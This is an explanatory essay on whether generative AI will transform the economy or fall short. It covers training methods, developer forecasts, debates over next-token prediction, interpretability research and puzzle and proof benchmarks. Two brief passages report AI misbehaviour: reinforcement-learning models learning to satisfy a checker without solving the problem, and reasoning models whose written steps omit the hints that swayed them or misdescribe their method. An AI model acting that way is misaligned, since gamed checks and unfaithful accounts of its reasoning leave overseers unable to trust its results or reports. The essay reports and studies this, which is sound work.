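# Is Generative AI a Lasting Transformation, or a Useful Technology That Falls Short of Its Promises?

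## What has generative AI promised, and what would count as falling short?

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images, sound or video in response to a request. It reached the general public in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI and its rivals, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now sell systems that answer questions, write programs and carry out office work. Their leaders expect later systems to match or exceed human experts and speed up science and economic growth. Sceptics think that the systems only predict text, that the gains from building larger ones will fade, and that generative AI will be a popular tool but not revolutionary.

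### How developers build a current system

Most of these products use a language model. This is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The cat sat on the", a model might give "mat" 60%, "floor" 15% and "sofa" 5%, and spread the rest over all other tokens. To write, the software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this thousands of times for a long answer.

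The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Developers feed the network a very large body of text and have it predict each token from the ones before. The error on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. It is about 0.5 if that probability was 60% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the error. The network picks up rules of grammar and facts of geography so far as they help it predict, without anyone programming them in. Pretraining takes a great deal of computation, or compute. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to a scientific review summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

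A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing a quiz. To make it useful, developers train it further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to favor the kinds of attempts that scored well.

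Reinforcement learning is older than chatbots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, recalled in an interview published by McDowell (2026) how his company's first system learned the video game Pong from the 20,000 pixels on the screen. For some months it lost every game 21–0. Then it won a point, perhaps by luck, and before long it won whole games. The method needs an occasional success to build on. Pretraining makes this possible for language models, because a model trained on a lot of mathematics will get some problems right at the first attempt. The method also needs a reliable score, which verifiable tasks, such as code with tests or a formal proof, provide easily because a computer can check the result.

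This training produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so the steps work like notes on scratch paper, and the model can use more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one. Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* noted that developers increasingly look for improvements in the stages after pretraining.

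An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to run a program or open a web page. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next command. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half still involved at least one human intervention.

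### What the developers promised, and by when

Anthropic set one of the most exact standards for expert-level ability. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and listed four properties:

- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines
- use of every interface open to a person doing digital work
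- independent work on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks
- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

Outsiders can test the last three by setting the tasks. The first is harder to test, since prize winners stand out partly for choosing good problems, and no standard exam measures that. The deadline is close, but the company's wording was not consistent. In its formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is much harder to refute than a forecast that they will. In January 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI was perhaps one to two years away, and possibly "considerably further out".

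Other developers speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, said "I think we'll hit AGI in 2026" in a December interview quoted in Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. That forecast expires at the end of this month. Hassabis said in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner.

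The trouble with all such dates is the definition. Hassabis means a system with every cognitive capability of the brain. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the term "hugely overloaded" in October 2025 and offered a different target, a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) recorded. A definition that someone could actually check appears in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of specialists and of forecasters with strong records. It requires a commercial system that:

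- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, about twenty years after Hassabis's date.

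The promises about scientific discovery have nearer deadlines. Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights". Five months later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) forecast "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Mathematics offers the clearest test, because a proof is right or wrong whoever produced it. A later section covers the theorems that models proved in 2026.

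OpenAI had also promised an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal, by its own definition and measurements. The more ambitious system due in March 2028 would, as Fortune (2026) described it, set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

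Amodei's boldest claim about science, reproduced in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), is his October 2024 prediction that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That period begins only once powerful AI exists, so the prediction has no calendar date and nobody can yet call it late.

The promises about economic growth are the largest and the vaguest. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that sustained growth in gross domestic product (GDP) of 10–20% a year "may be possible", and credited the suggestion to his 2024 essay. But the essay, in the extract kept by the website AI for Less Suffering, had called 20% a "dream scenario" for the developing world, so his later claim was broader. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, compared with about seven years at 10% and under four at 20%. Such growth would almost certainly show up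 in official statistics, but Amodei gave no year for it.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis expected an impact of "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". He has said it would unfold over a decade instead of a century, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. That decade would also start when AGI arrives. Amodei did give a time frame for one economic forecast. He said in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest.

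### Three questions that the debate often merges

Whether generative AI keeps its promises depends on whether people keep using it, whether its capabilities keep growing, and whether it changes the economy.

There is already strong evidence that generative AI is widely used. It reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and 88% of organisations now use AI, according to the directors of Stanford University's annual AI Index, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026). These figures include both people who occasionally try a chatbot and people who depend on one. Still, Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the outline of a five-yearly study of the field, describes daily use by a substantial share of the world's population.

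Official planners have left open how far AI capabilities will advance. A study described in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* presents four plausible paths to 2030, from stalled to accelerated progress. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* likewise allows for progress that slows, continues or accelerates.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks but called the evidence for whole economies "early and mixed". In May 2026, Thompson noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that US economic growth was average and unemployment was still under 5%, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared.

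Progress in capabilities may not match changes in use or daily life. In 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expected capabilities to stall while use continued. OpenAI forecast rapid technical progress but a day-to-day life that would "still feel surprisingly constant", because habits and institutions change slowly.

The economy could change even if capabilities stop growing. OpenAI called the gap between what models can do and what most people do with them "immense". If that is right, firms could spend years reorganising their work around the models they already have. So a slowdown at the laboratories would not settle whether generative AI will transform the economy, and neither would a machine proving a famous theorem.

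### Four possible outcomes

One possible outcome is abandonment, which would show up as a lasting fall in the share of people and firms that use generative AI, even where it is cheap. A fall in stock prices would not be enough to show it, since people can keep using a product after its investors have lost their money. Almost nobody predicts abandonment. Even Marcus, in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, expected programmers and marketers to keep using their tools.

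Marcus argued that generative AI was a useful but limited tool. Language models state falsehoods fluently, a fault known as hallucination, and he saw no reason to expect a solution soon. Programmers can tolerate the fault because they are trained to find and fix errors. He thought many other customers could not, and that without a solution the industry would probably never earn a trillion dollars a year. Generative AI will have turned out this way if its use levels off and stays concentrated in a few kinds of work, people still check most of its output, and it has no visible effect on national productivity even after firms have had many years to adapt.

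In a 2025 survey of the same expert panel, experts on average expected 28% of panellists to judge in 2030 that AI had become a useful assistant without transformative impact (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expected 23% to judge that a rapid scenario had occurred, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

The third outcome is that generative AI becomes a general-purpose technology on the scale of electricity, spreading through the whole economy and prompting further inventions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this outcome, which they call "normal technology". Most industries would use generative AI, and products and firms would be designed around it. Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, would rise over a decade or more. Overall growth would stay within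 the range that past technologies have produced.

Whether that would count as falling short depends on which of the developers' promises we judge it by. It would come nowhere near ten Industrial Revolutions in a decade, but in the same essay Hassabis also compares AGI to the discovery of electricity. *You Guys Didn't Need to Sell AI So Hard*, an essay from about late 2024 in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued that promising a revolution, as AI's sellers have, sets people up to be disappointed by an invention that is merely great.

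Hassabis and Amodei defend the fourth outcome, a faster break with past growth. The decisive sign would be growth at several times the usual rate, sustained for years across many industries. A boom in data-centre construction alone would not qualify. An earlier sign would be AI systems that design better successors with little human help. According to Thompson, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60%.

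Independent specialists divide their forecasts among the last three outcomes. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. By spring 2026 the panel's forecasts had moved somewhat closer to those of the laboratories. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts then gave a 35% chance that AI's impact on society by 2040 would rank with that of electricity, 24% with that of agriculture, and 11% with that of the rise of humans. The remaining probability, about 30%, was for an impact smaller than electricity's.

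## Does predicting the next token rule out thinking?

Some sceptics expect little from generative AI because they believe a system that only guesses the next token cannot think, and so cannot become the expert its developers promise, however much they spend on it. There are two separate arguments for this view. The first is that nothing could learn what words mean from text alone. The second is that a system that writes one token at a time must eventually go wrong.

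### The octopus and the parrot

Two computational linguists, Bender and Koller, make the best-known argument about meaning in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU stands for natural language understanding). They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means working out that intention from it. They argue that a model trained on text cannot learn the relation because it receives a vast number of expressions but none of the intentions.

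In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can reply convincingly with "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to respond that way to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything. Bender and Koller argue that years of extra eavesdropping would make no difference, because people constantly have new things to say about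 a changing world.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a language model's output seems meaningful because readers supply the coherence themselves. People interpret language by guessing at a speaker's beliefs and intentions, even when there is no speaker. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning, and calls it a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means random).

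The octopus argument combines a prediction with a definition. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they prompted GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with the bear emergency, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice, and some models have proved famous theorems, as the next section describes. But these models don't learn from form alone. Developers also train them on images and the results of running code, and Bender and Koller had allowed that such data could supply part of the missing connection. So the success of these models does not refute the argument, which as stated does not apply to them.

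No test result can refute this definition of understanding. Bender and Koller considered what would follow if a model learned to translate accurately from separate collections of text in two languages, and concluded that accurate translation would then turn out not to require understanding. That is consistent, but if a system can translate well without understanding, forecasters can't use its lack of understanding to predict which tasks it will fail.

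### The arithmetic of compounding errors

The argument about reliability does include a forecast. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. In March 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he spoke on the sceptical side of a New York University debate, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, and showed a slide on which he called models of this kind "doomed".

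If every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, and no later token can bring it back, then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is acceptable is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At one error per 1,000 tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens is acceptable about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. Better training lowers *e*, but halving it only doubles the length an answer can reach with the same chance of being acceptable. LeCun repeated the word "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

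The algebra is correct, but it rests on assumptions that Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate stays constant, errors are independent of one another, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The assumption matters because errors can cluster. If ten answers of 1,000 tokens each contain ten errors in total, all in the same answer, the error rate is one in 1,000, but the other nine answers are perfect.

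The assumption about recovery matters even more. Suppose that whenever an answer has gone wrong, the model has a 1% chance, *r*, of correcting it at each token. The share of acceptable answers then settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*), here 0.01/0.011, or about 91%, and stays there however long the answers get.

| Length in tokens | Acceptable at the end, without repair | Acceptable at the end, with a 1% chance of repair per token |
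|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 91% |

In the right-hand column, an answer that contains a mistake and a correction counts as acceptable, since that is usually good enough for the person who asked. An early exchange on the forum LessWrong, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, included the objection that a model can write a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

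In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose another answer to the problem of compounding errors. They argue that only 5–10% of tokens involve consequential choices, and that errors concentrate there. Concentration alone does not make an error-free text more likely. If all the errors occur in 90 of every 1,000 tokens and the average is still one error per 1,000, each of those 90 has an error rate of about 1.1%, and the chance of getting all of them right is again 37%. The argument works only if the number of consequential tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, but they have not measured it.

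### Do models repair their mistakes?

One kind of model does worse than LeCun assumed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired common words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without writing intermediate steps, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this test had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

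The researchers then altered the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the worse the model did at turn 100, and making the model larger did not fix this. This is likely because a network trained to continue text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Reasoning models did not have this problem. Versions of Qwen3 trained through reinforcement learning to write out their steps were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues could not tell whether this was because of the training or because the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the models' input. When the task required a single long response, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy. Under LeCun's formula, that would require an error rate of about one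 in 10,000 additions. The task is far simpler than office work, where a model has to decide what to do next.

Evidence from messier tasks is mixed. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them, about 52%, without help. In the purely web-based tasks, they recovered from only 66 of 201. LeCun's formula assumes that agents never recover from errors, so it does not describe these systems, but agents that leave about half of their errors uncorrected are not dependable.

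Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), at the software company Postman, compared the formula with actual results in *APIFlow-Bench*. They gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked subtasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record. The models completed 93% of the subtasks when given each one separately. If errors were independent, they should have completed 41% of the 20-subtask chains, but they completed 74%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on. Successful runs typically made just 14 calls to the simulated services, so many of them probably skipped steps that the formula counts. The comparison therefore overstates how far the models exceeded the formula's prediction. Their success also fell as the chains grew longer.

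Models may not get better at repairing their own errors as their other abilities improve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models in which the weakest, GPT-3.5, corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest corrected 16.7%. The strongest model made far fewer errors, but those may have been deeper and harder to correct. These models are old, though the same could happen with newer ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a slightly more detailed model than the table above and similarly concludes that success on long tasks depends mainly on how often a system detects an error and recovers. That rate differs between systems and can change with training, so the compounding argument does not establish a fixed limit on the length of tasks a language model can complete.

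### What the training objective leaves open

The phrase "it only predicts the next token" describes what a network learns to do in pretraining, not how it does it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, illustrated the difference in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. In his example, a long detective story stops just as the detective is about to name the culprit, so the next token is a name. The obvious way for a network to reliably give the right name a high probability is to keep track of the clues, the motives and who was where. Predicting the token well may therefore take something very like reasoning.

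This reply shows only that prediction *could* lead to reasoning. Training rewards anything that lowers the error, including shortcuts, so a network might instead learn that in such books the first suspect is rarely guilty. Bender and Koller cite a test of argument comprehension on which BERT, a Google model from 2018, did remarkably well. When other researchers added altered copies of the questions so that telltale words no longer gave away the answers, BERT's score fell to the level of guessing.

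*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a case where the objective itself encourages a shortcut. The network has to find a route from a central point where several corridors begin, only one of which reaches the goal. During pretraining it always sees the correct route so far, so after the first step it only has to follow the corridor it is already in. As a result, it never learns to choose a corridor, and when it has to find a route on its own, it picks the first step at random. This is a different problem from compounding errors, because the network lacks the skill from the start.

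In pretraining, a model is trained to predict the token a human author wrote next. Reinforcement learning changes that objective, and there may be no human text to imitate. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem 16 times and gets the right answer three times. Training makes the tokens in those three attempts more probable and the tokens in the others less probable, whether or not any person would have written them.

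Reinforcement learning also gives the model practice at correcting its own mistakes. Published text seldom includes the author's false starts, so pretraining offers few examples of an error followed by a correction. In reinforcement learning, an attempt that goes wrong, changes course and ends correctly earns full marks, and training strengthens the change of course along with the rest of the attempt. After enough of this training, the model's probabilities are no longer estimates of what a person would write next and are closer to a strategy for scoring well. The model still writes one token at a time, but predicting human text is no longer its only training goal. However, a model can also learn to satisfy the checker without solving the problem.

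### What researchers have found inside the networks

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it has learned a shortcut or a method. In an early and influential attempt in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues used the board game Othello. They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on millions of games written as lists of moves. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board, yet almost every move it predicted was legal. They then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe was correct about 98% of the time.

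A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited Othello-GPT's internal activity to flip a disc in its representation of the board. The network then began to predict moves that were legal on the edited board. A network trained only to predict tokens had built a representation of the board those tokens referred to, and used it to predict moves.

However, Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, and later work showed that such internal models can be badly flawed. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes through New York. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its directions contained streets that do not exist, and its performance dropped when the researchers forced it to take detours.

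Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied a more ambitious method to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the network out of "features". Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept. The researchers traced how features influenced one another on a given request, then tested these findings by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

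The researchers asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the first word of the second line, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So the model's choice of a later word shaped the words before it, which is a modest form of planning.

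The researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. The model had not simply looked up the answer, nor had it used the method children learn at school.

These findings have major limits. The substitute only approximates the original network, and the researchers said their method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the requests they tried. The published cases are among the successes, so although they show that planning and multi-step calculation occur inside a language model, they don't show how often.

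Findings from one kind of task may not carry over to another. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 worked answers from two Llama models, one about nine times the size of the other. On legal questions, the smaller model's internal states varied along 501 independent directions and the larger model's along 274. On mathematics, the number was 501 for both. The study has a single author and measures the shape of the activity without identifying what the network computes, so it is much weaker evidence than an experiment that intervenes on the network's internal states.

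### Why written steps help, and what they can hide

LeCun also objected in the 2024 interview that a language model uses the same amount of computation for each token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible to answer, because every token passes through the same fixed number of layers. People spend longer on harder problems. But as he acknowledged, total computation grows with the number of tokens in the answer, which is why writing out the steps helps.

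Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, worked out how many intermediate tokens a language model needs to write to solve certain problems. In their mathematical model, each time the system produces a token, only a short summary and a few individual tokens can pass from the earlier part of the text to the later part. One problem is to decide whether a string of *n* digits contains more ones than zeros. If the system writes too few intermediate tokens, there are always two strings with opposite answers that it cannot tell apart, so it gives the same answer for both and gets one wrong. To avoid this, the number of tokens has to grow at least in proportion to *n*. Deciding whether a route connects two points in a network similarly requires a number of tokens that grows at least in proportion to the number of links.

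With enough written steps, this limited system can solve any problem that a computer program can solve. Writing one token at a time is therefore no barrier in principle, although the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right steps. The amount of computation can still make long inputs impractical. Each new token is computed from all the earlier ones, so on these problems the total computation grows at least with the square of the input length, and an input ten times as long needs at least a hundred times the computation. In tests by Tomlinson and colleagues, the number of tokens GPT-5.2 used grew roughly in proportion to the input length, and reasoning models performed substantially worse when they were allowed too few tokens.

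Written steps can thus be necessary for an answer and still be a poor account of how the model reached it. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, warns that such steps may be after-the-fact rationalisations. In the addition example, when Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the traced paths. Claude had learned how people explain addition separately from how to add.

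Anthropic also tested reasoning models, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written steps 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and they could often have answered the test questions without writing anything down. When a problem is too hard to solve without notes, the written steps are more likely to contribute to the answer. Even so, a sensible-looking chain of steps is weak evidence of how a model reached its conclusion.

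### Three meanings of "thinking"

If thinking means computation that solves problems, next-token prediction does not rule it out. Networks trained to predict tokens can represent a situation, plan a few words ahead and combine intermediate results, and writing out steps extends what they can compute. How well models do this, and on which problems, has to be tested. Most of what developers promise, from automated research to office work, requires thinking only in this sense.

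If thinking requires an understanding grounded in the world, the evidence that language models think is partial. Othello-GPT linked its tokens to the state of a board but not to any physical disc, and no experiment described here shows that a model has the communicative intentions that Bender and Koller require. LeCun adds that much of what babies learn by watching the world never appears in text. The philosopher Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that a being with no senses could think in principle, though with significant limits on what it could think about. He does not claim that language models think, but his argument removes one reason to be certain that they cannot.

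If thinking means conscious thought, none of these studies measures it. A network could plan a rhyme with or without experiencing it. In a debate with LeCun that The Decoder covered, the physicist Adam Brown hoped that this "unbundling" of intelligence would help solve the puzzle of human consciousness. The commercial promises do not depend on whether AI is conscious, since a drug designed by an unconscious system would work just as well.

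## What do failed puzzles and proved theorems show about reasoning?

Researchers keep finding puzzles with simple rules that leading language models cannot solve, and sceptics cite these as evidence that the models reason poorly. Yet in 2026 language models settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, including one that dates from 1859, and enthusiasts cite these results as evidence that the models reason well. The two kinds of test measure different things.

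### School arithmetic with small changes

In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. It got about 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT, and its accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. A pocket calculator gets them all right because it follows a procedure. Marcus concluded that the model was generalising from similar examples and had never learned what multiplication is. He thought a hybrid of a language model and conventional software might work.

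Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple looked for the same weakness in word problems. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), they turned 100 questions from a school arithmetic benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions, although the arithmetic was no harder. Scores fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. With such remarks, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 95% to 63%, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from 95% to 77%.

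The models in Apple's study are now more than two years old. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's top school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools or code. The olympiad does not test whether a model ignores irrelevant remarks, so newer models may still be misled by them. But language models can now solve problems harder than school arithmetic.

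### Why models failed at the Tower of Hanoi

Apple's next study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), had more influence. Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 1,023 for ten.

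The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, all from early 2025. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero by about ten. Near that point they also began to write fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference. This result was the most damaging, because following a known procedure should be easier than discovering one.

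Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which began as a joke but raised two serious objections. One was that the models ran out of tokens, because Apple's researchers required a full list of moves and allowed 64,000 tokens. This explains only some of the failures. If a move takes about ten tokens, the list for 13 discs exceeds the limit at about 82,000 tokens, but the list for ten discs takes only about 10,000. Lawsen also showed that models could write a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs. But that program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have memorised it.

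Lawsen also objected, correctly, that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Apple's researchers had counted these cases as failures. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, while it almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31, so the number of moves was not the only thing that made a puzzle hard. Apple's researchers suspected that the model had seen few examples of the larger river crossings in training.

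*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a July 2025 replication by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, supported each side on one puzzle. When the researchers used only solvable versions of River Crossing, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight discs, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages.

Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the 20-disc version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Ordinary software kept track of the discs and prompted the model for one move at a time, repeating each prompt until one answer led the others by a large enough margin. The earlier collapse therefore did not happen because models can't work out a single move. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the procedure, so their result does not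 show whether a model could have found it.

### Puzzles and proofs that defeated models in 2026

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) broadened the test to 21 puzzles on grids. In one of them, Tents, the player places tents next to trees so that each row and column contains a given number. Each puzzle had four levels of difficulty, and all four models did far worse at the highest.

| Model | Trivial | Easy for people | Normal for people | Hard for people |
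|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% | 0% |

Writing more did not keep the models from failing. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged about 61,000 tokens per puzzle at the hardest level and solved 1%. GPT-5 wrote only 15% more at the hardest level than at the one below, so it may have stopped early, somewhat as Apple's researchers had observed. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and Berdoz and colleagues tested no later OpenAI model, so their study doesn't show whether newer ones do better.

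Accuracy can also decline smoothly as a problem gets longer. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) gave five versions of a DeepSeek model four simple tasks, such as adding a list of numbers. The chance of a correct sum fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list, much as LeCun's argument about compounding errors implies. It fell by a factor of about 2.7 for every 26 extra numbers with the smallest model, and for every 364 with the largest. The largest model was 47 times the size of the smallest but could handle lists only about 14 times as long. Newer models can probably handle much longer lists, since GPT-5 managed far longer sums in the similar test by Sinha and colleagues.

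*OEIS-Equiv* (Lin and Chen, November 2026) seems even more damaging. It tested six models on 200 pairs of short programs, each pair producing the same sequence of numbers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written one program in each pair, and an automated search had found the other, which looked nothing like code a person would write. The models had to prove that the two programs give the same output for every input. DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved none of the 200, and the best model, MiniMax-M3, proved three. One-line scripts of standard proof commands proved 21, including 13 that no model proved.

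Lin and Chen infer that writing correct code and reasoning about it are different abilities, but their design makes the gap look wider than it is. The models had to write each proof without running it, whereas Lin and Chen found their one-line scripts by testing candidates on a computer. They defend this by noting that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written its programs without feedback. But they had discarded the programs that failed to run or gave wrong outputs, so the 200 that remained were all successes. They made no similar allowance for failed proofs. They also tested no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The study is good evidence that some recent models cannot write this kind of proof without running it.

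### What a proof checker does

The proofs in that study were written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that is also the main reason to believe the mathematical results of 2026. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean dates from 2013 and spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking that a long proof requires.

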